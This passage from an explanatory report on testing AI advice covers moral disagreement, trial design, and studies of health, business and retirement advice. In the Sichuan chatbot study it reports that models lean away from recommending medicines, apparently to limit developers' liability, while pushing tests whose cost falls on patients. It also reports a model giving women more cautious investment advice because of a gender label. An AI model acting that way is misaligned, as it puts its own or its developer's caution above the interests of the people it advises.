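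The panel's answers depend on who is on it. In some communities, refusing a brother would be shameful, and 20 people from one of them might reject that choice almost unanimously. Haas and colleagues call this the problem of pluralism, and suggest that developing evaluations for particular cultures may take a global effort. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), summarizing their work, notes a related difficulty, which is that a model can answer from several incompatible moral standpoints instead of a stable one. If an assistant reasons from family duty on Monday and from individual choice on Tuesday, the sister will get whichever standpoint happens to come up, without knowing there was another.

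#### False precision about right and wrong

A moral verdict is falsely precise when it rules out views that the reasons support. In the worked case, lending her brother £2,000 had a higher expected value than lending him £6,000 or refusing, but the verdict "You owe him £2,000" would still be falsely precise. Nobody compared £2,000 with £1,500, and a loan having the best expected value doesn't mean she is obliged to make it.

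The evaluator can test how much moral disagreement a recommendation survives. Some people would say that the sister should give her brother's livelihood more weight than she did in the worked case, and others less. Multiply the £2,400 and £1,400 that she put on his keeping the van by *k*, where *k* is 1 for the weight she gives it now. With the same 20% chance of default, the expected values are:

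- lending £6,000: 2,400*k* − 1,800
- lending £2,000: 1,400*k* − 400
- refusing: 0.

Lending £2,000 is the best of the three options for any *k* between about 0.29 and 1.4, so people who disagree widely about how much a brother's livelihood should count can still agree on the smaller loan. If the sister ought to give it 1.5 times the weight (*k* = 1.5), the full loan is best, unless her partner's objection rules it out. An assistant that said "I'd lend £2,000, unless you think his work should count for much more than you've suggested" would be about as precise as the reasons allow.

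Evaluators can introduce false precision as well. *Governing AI through character* uses the term "moral compression" for turning varied moral views and disagreements into a portable principle, label, score or ordered list. Suppose half of a panel rates refusing the loan at 0 out of 100 for wrongness and the other half rates it at 80. The average is 40, or "somewhat wrong", which none of the panelists believes. A developer who trained an assistant to match that average would teach it to tell the sister that refusing is a minor fault. Reporting both groups and their reasons, and giving the assistant credit for telling her that people disagree and why, would be more accurate.

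## Following advice through to its results

An assistant could recommend the £2,000 loan, explain fairly why people disagree about refusing a brother, and get full marks from every reader, yet leave the sister no better off than if she had talked to a friend. To find out whether advice helps, researchers have to track what happens to people who received it and compare them with similar people who didn't.

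### Setting up a fair comparison

Suppose researchers recruit 2,000 people whose relatives have just asked them for a loan, and a computer randomly gives half of them access to the assistant. Random assignment matters because people who choose to consult an assistant may be more organised than those who don't, or more worried about money, and either could affect how the loan turns out. With 1,000 people in each group, these differences and the effects of luck roughly cancel out.

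The comparison group should do whatever people would do without the assistant, such as asking a friend, searching the web or getting no help. If the researchers banned all other help, they would overstate the assistant's value. If they gave everyone in the group an hour with a debt adviser, the assistant might look useless compared with help that few people can get.

The researchers also have to choose the main outcome before seeing any results. For the loan, it could be whether the person misses a rent or bill payment in the next 12 months. If they measured 20 unrelated outcomes and the assistant affected none of them, they would still have a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" effect at the usual 5% level.

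The trial has to last long enough for the outcome to happen. Three weeks into an 11-month loan, the researchers would know who had lent money but not who had been repaid. The trial also needs enough people, and even 2,000 may be too few. If 10% of the comparison group miss a payment and the assistant cuts that to 8%, the researchers need about 3,200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

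### Being offered advice and following it

Some people who get access to an assistant never open it, and some who open it ignore what they read. The effect of the offer is the difference between everyone who got access and everyone who didn't, whatever they did with it. Suppose the offer cuts missed payments by 2 percentage points, but only 20% of people use the assistant. If the offer did nothing for the other 80%, the users must account for the whole reduction, so using the assistant cut their missed payments by 2 / 0.2 = 10 points. In general,

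effect of use = effect of the offer / share of people who use the assistant because of the offer.

A bank deciding whether to offer its customers an assistant needs to know the effect of the offer. The effect of using the assistant matters more to someone who already intends to use one, but it applies only to the kind of person who takes up the offer, and the estimate is too large if the offer also affected people who didn't take it up.

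Simply comparing people who followed the advice with people who didn't can be misleading, as in the example below, where the advice has no effect.

| | People | Follow the advice | Miss no payments, whether or not they follow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organised people | 500 | 90% | 90% |
| Disorganised people | 500 | 30% | 50% |

Of the 600 people who follow the advice, 480 (80%) miss no payments, compared with 220 (55%) of the 400 who don't follow it. The advice appears to help a great deal only because organised people are more likely both to follow advice and to pay their bills. Adjusting for age and income wouldn't remove this bias unless they were closely correlated with how organised people were.

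### The UK trial of personal advice

Luettgau and colleagues ran their trial at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI. In July 2025, 2,302 adults chose health, careers or relationships and answered questions about that area of their lives. A computer then assigned each person to one of nine conditions for a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o.

In eight of the conditions, people discussed a problem in their chosen area. These conditions covered every combination of three settings: whether the model's instructions stressed safety, whether they called for concrete steps, and whether the model was given the person's details and questionnaire answers. In the ninth condition, people talked about a hobby or interest. About 95% of participants completed a follow-up two to three weeks later.

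By then, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. Giving the model personal details raised the first group's rate from 73.6% to 77.7%. Instructing it to give concrete steps made no reliable difference. This is some evidence that specificity alone doesn't make people act, although the instruction only slightly increased how much advice the model gave.

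An AI judge rated the stakes of each conversation's main piece of advice by how consequential, time-consuming and hard to reverse it was. The share of people who followed the advice did not fall reliably as the stakes rose, and it stayed above 60% for high-stakes advice. The estimated trend was downward, however, so a modest fall is possible. People with moderately severe problems followed advice most often, but 62% of those who called their problem very severe also followed it.

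Luettgau and colleagues see this as a possible sign that people misjudge what AI can do. But high-stakes advice can be right, and people should follow it when it is, as when they are told to get a lump checked. The researchers measured whether the advice was safe but not whether it was correct, so the trial can't show whether people followed too much of it.

The main well-being measure combined about 90 questionnaire items on mood, sleep, physical symptoms, work and social life into one score. Scores of this kind usually have a standard deviation of about 1. Relative to their starting scores, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group straight after the conversation. By the follow-up the gap had shrunk to 0.02, with a plausible range from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher, so any lasting benefit over a chat about hobbies was tiny.

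People who followed the advice improved more than people who didn't, by 0.11 at the follow-up, but the same gap in the hobby group was 0.17. Without that comparison group, readers could have taken the 0.11 as evidence that AI advice makes people happier. Perhaps acting on any suggestion is good for people, or perhaps those who were already prepared to make changes were more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

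Between 6% and 8% of participants got noticeably worse on short screening questionnaires for depression or anxiety, but the rates were similar in every condition. Without the comparison group, these rates would have looked worrying.

#### What the trial could have missed

The figures for how many people followed advice are self-reported. The 59.5% figure also doesn't show how many people would have acted on their problem without advice, because the hobby group reported on hobby tips, and trying a new board game is easier than confronting a manager. Everyone had picked a problem area beforehand, so the researchers could have asked both groups about the same actions.

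Two to three weeks is short, and general well-being is a poor test of career advice. Someone who followed good advice to look for a better job might have sent three applications by then and heard nothing back. Someone who rightly complained about their boss might feel worse for months. The score also changed little from one session to the next (the correlations were at least 0.89), so one good decision was unlikely to shift it much. A trial of career advice could count applications and interviews, then check people's pay and job satisfaction after a year. To compare different kinds of problems, researchers could ask everyone at the start what they most wanted to change and later ask how much it had changed.

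The well-being result is still relevant. Many people turn to an assistant because they feel bad, and they might reasonably expect its advice to leave them feeling better than a conversation about gardening would.

Participants also had protection that ordinary users lack. A second model checked every message and had GPT-4o rewrite any that it flagged as harmful. When the researchers later reviewed the flagged messages, they judged that 0.09% of all messages were potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 participants would have seen at least one. The true figures could be higher, because the review didn't cover messages the filter had missed. The filter classified 96% of test examples correctly, but the researchers had already removed the many examples that the experts disagreed about. The trial is therefore reassuring about GPT-4o with a filter, in one short conversation, for adults who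 weren't in crisis.

### Where good advice gets lost

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) used invented medical cases to test whether people reach the right answer, which the UK trial did not measure. The 1,298 participants, all in the UK, each received one or two of ten cases written by doctors, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. They had to choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Three groups each had a different language model to help them. The comparison group used whatever they normally would, mostly web searches and their own knowledge.

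The experiment took place in 2024 with models that are now old. Given the full text of a case, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time. They were no better than the comparison group at choosing what to do, and the comparison group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

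| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full case | Named one in conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 66% |
| Llama 3 | 99% | 67% |
| Command R+ | 91% | 73% |

The second column is lower partly because people left out information. The researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with incomplete information. The person mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

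Even when the model named a relevant condition, people often didn't use it. On average, the models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Of the conditions on people's final lists, 39% were relevant, hardly better than if they had picked at random from the model's suggestions. Experiments with planted errors also found that people were bad at telling good suggestions from bad ones, but here the models made the errors themselves.

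Raising GPT-4o's score on the full cases from 95% to 100% would have prevented almost none of the loss, because most of it came in the conversation. Making the model ask about missing symptoms and say clearly which explanation was most urgent would have helped more.

Tests without human participants didn't reveal the problem. Bean and colleagues scored the models on exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model got over 80% right while the people using it scored below 20%. When they replaced the participants with language models playing patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time and did well on different cases than real people did. A model playing a patient probably describes its symptoms more completely than a person does.

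The participants read about symptoms they didn't have. Real patients know more about their symptoms but may also be frightened or in a hurry. Newer models may be better at asking questions, but anyone who claims this should test them with people, because the older models' excellent scores when tested alone predicted so little about how they would do with people.

### A chatbot before the doctor's appointment

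*Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent experiment with real patients, run with a public hospital in Sichuan, China, in June and early July 2025. When a patient booked an appointment online, a computer decided at random whether to send them a link to a medical chatbot. The main comparison covers 11,666 visits. Patients with and without the link saw the same doctors, so differences between doctors can't explain the results.

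Patients used the chatbot before only 17% of the visits for which it was offered. Younger, male and employed patients used it more, so the researchers estimated the effect of using it from the effect of being offered it.

| Outcome | Effect of the offer | Estimated effect of use |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor prescribed any medicine | −4.6 points | −27 points |
| Doctor prescribed an antibiotic | −1.5 points | −9 points |
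| Doctor ordered a diagnostic test | +2.7 points | +16 points |
| Patient returned within two weeks | −1.2 points | −7 points |

On average, 87% of visits ended with a prescription and 23% included a test. The 27-point figure is very large for a conversation that usually lasted one or two exchanges, and it depends on the assumption that the link had no effect on patients who didn't use it. The effect on return visits was only marginally significant.

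These changes match the advice in the chat logs. When the chatbot mentioned tests, it recommended them without any caution 94.5% of the time, compared with 7.8% for antibiotics. Chen and colleagues sent the patients' opening messages to six other models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and all of them also favored tests over antibiotics, to different degrees. The researchers argue that developers make models wary of recommending medicines partly to avoid legal liability, while the patient and the health system bear the cost of an unnecessary test.

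Among users who answered a survey, 84% called the chatbot very helpful, but it is unknown whether it improved anyone's health. Doctors in China often overprescribe antibiotics, so fewer prescriptions could be an improvement, but some patients who needed antibiotics may not have been prescribed them. Return visits may have fallen because patients recovered or because they gave up on the hospital. Chen and colleagues decline to say whether patients were better off overall. They could learn more by having independent doctors review a sample of the records without knowing who had been offered the chatbot.

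The experiment also shows that self-reports can differ from behaviour. Of the surveyed patients with access to the chatbot, 84.5% said they intended to follow the doctor's advice fully, compared with about 90% of those without it. Yet hospital records show that both groups bought their medicines and completed their tests at similar rates. The survey had a 13% response rate, so respondents may not have been typical.

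Some effects may also last longer than others. Between October and December, patients who had been offered the chatbot were no less likely than others to get a prescription, but their visits were still 1.6 points more likely to include a test, a marginally significant difference.

### Business advice in Kenya

An earlier trial measured something closer to what people wanted from the advice, which was money. For *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) recruited 640 small-business owners in Kenya, starting in May 2023. Half got a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp that answered each question with three to five suggestions. The other half got a standard business guide. Earlier research suggests that few people read such guides, but giving one to the second group meant that both groups had a similar reason to please the researchers by reporting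 good results.

The researchers chose in advance to measure an index of weekly and monthly revenue and profit. They surveyed owners three times before the trial and four times in the two months after it began, because small businesses' takings vary a lot from week to week. The AI adviser's estimated average effect was an increase of 0.05 standard deviations in the index, with a plausible range from −0.06 to 0.16, so the trial showed no clear effect.

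The researchers had also planned to compare owners whose businesses started above or below the median. The weaker businesses did nearly 10% worse with the AI adviser than with the guide, while the stronger ones may have done about 15% better. The gain for the stronger businesses was not statistically significant at the usual level, but the difference between the two groups was. This was one of three such comparisons, and the researchers didn't adjust for that, so another trial would need to confirm the difference.

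Otis and colleagues at first thought that owners of weaker businesses did worse because they asked for help with harder problems. The later journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, drops that explanation. It attributes the gap to which suggestions the owners chose to carry out, and finds that the gap doesn't appear to come from the questions or the answers. If that is right, an evaluator who read only the chat logs would have missed the harm, because both groups got similar advice. An adviser that offers five suggestions leaves the owner to work out which one suits the business, and the owner of a struggling business may be least able to do that.

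GPT-4 is an old model, so these effect sizes may not apply to current assistants. The comparison between stronger and weaker users is still worth planning into any new trial.

### Simulating results that take decades

Two months is a short time to see the results of business advice, and far too short for pension advice. A trial of whether AI advice makes people richer at 60 would take 35 years if it started with 25-year-olds, and by then nobody would be using the same assistant. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) simulated the results instead in *AI Financial Advice*.

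They asked 1,000 American adults to write three messages to an AI adviser, describing their finances, asking how much to spend and asking how to invest. They then created 1,000 simulated people who start work at 22 with no savings, retire at 65 and die by 90. For each year of a simulated life:

1. The program picks the messages of a real person of similar age, income and employment status, and replaces the figures in them with the simulated person's own.
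2. GPT-5.2 answers in up to 200 words.
3. A smaller model turns the answer into amounts to spend, save and invest.
4. The program randomly draws the year's events, such as a pay rise, a job loss or a fall in share prices, and updates the person's savings.

In one example, a 26-year-old earning $68,810 before tax has $24,380 saved. The model converts GPT-5.2's advice into $44,378 of spending, $5,400 put into safe assets and $12,445 put into diversified share funds.

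*What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice* (Blumberg, 2026) reports that nearly all the simulated people who followed the AI advice had more than $10,000 by age 30, while around 40% of the people who wrote the messages had less than that. The advice also led almost all the simulated people to own shares, mostly through diversified funds, and to hold a smaller proportion of them after about 45. Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra gave similar advice.

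#### Comparing the advice with an economic model

The researchers judged the advice by comparing it with the results of an economic life-cycle model. This model calculates how much a person should spend, save and invest each year to get the most satisfaction from spending over their lifetime, given the risks they face. GPT-5.2's advice matched these calculations on the broad principles but differed on several details.

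The AI's advice differed most from the economic model after a job loss. Income fell by about half, and the AI's advice cut spending by a similar proportion, even when the person had plenty of savings. In the model, people drew on their savings and their spending barely fell. The AI also told retired people to withdraw 4% of their savings or less in over 98% of cases, following a popular rule of thumb, while the model had them spend their savings faster. It rarely told people to rebalance their investments after prices changed.

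The economic model saved as much as the AI recommended only when the researchers assumed that people value spending next year about 3% more than the same spending now. Economists usually assume that people value later spending less. A more detailed message, written by the researchers, lowered the figure to −1%, which is a typical value. It also led to steadier spending, but it didn't fix the lack of rebalancing.

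These differences count as mistakes only if the economic model is right, and it makes strong assumptions:

- People care about their own spending and not about leaving money to their children.
- Future incomes and investment returns follow patterns estimated from past American data.
- Nobody can borrow, and the model leaves out decisions about housing, insurance and credit.
- Individual shares and assets such as cryptocurrency can't improve on a mix of bonds and a diversified share fund.

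Because of the last assumption, diversified funds would always come out ahead in the model, so its results can't be used as evidence that they are better. The ban on borrowing matters more for ordinary users. "Debt" was one of the most common words in the messages, but the simulation doesn't include credit card debt, so it can't measure the benefit of sensible advice about it. It couldn't assess the sister's loan either.

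The simulation also assumes that people follow the advice exactly, every year, for life. Choukhmane and colleagues stress that it measures the effect of following advice, not of receiving it. They suggest that the AI's high savings targets may make sense if people usually fall short of them. If people save about half of what an adviser recommends, telling them to save 20% of their income is a reasonable way to get them to save 10%, but that advice would be scored as too high under the economic model.

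#### Who wrote the message

The researchers repeated the simulation using messages from one group of people at a time, while keeping incomes, job losses and investment returns the same. The differences in wealth therefore came only from what people wrote and how the AI answered.

| Messages written by | Average wealth at 60 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| People who got any of five financial literacy questions wrong, compared with those who got them all right | $46,000 less (4.1%) | Smaller share of wealth in equities |
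| People who hadn't recently used AI for financial advice, compared with those who had | $100,000 less (5.7%) | Less saving |
| Women, compared with men | $60,000 less (4.1%) | Smaller share of wealth in equities |

To find out why men and women got different advice, the researchers randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to messages that didn't reveal the writer's gender. When the label matched the writer's gender, the AI recommended that women put 1.5 percentage points less into diversified shares that year than men. About two-thirds of the gap came from what the person had written and one-third from the label. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* (2026) notes that the AI may be making a reasonable guess about women's circumstances or preferences, or repeating a bias from its training data. If it is guessing, it could tell the user and ask about their actual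 circumstances and preferences.

Advice that leaves someone with less wealth at 60 isn't always worse. A cautious person may be right to hold fewer shares and end up with less, because shares grow faster than bonds on average but can lose a lot of value. The AI told people with lower financial literacy to save slightly more than others. The wealth gap is harder to defend when the label alone causes it, because the person's finances and attitude to risk are the same.

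Researchers could combine a simulation like this with a trial. They would offer an assistant to a random half of a large group of savers and record what both halves save and invest over the first year. They would then run the simulation on those amounts instead of the AI's recommendations. If people raised their savings only a third as much as the assistant advised, the simulated gain would be much smaller. The researchers would still have to guess whether the new habit would last until retirement.
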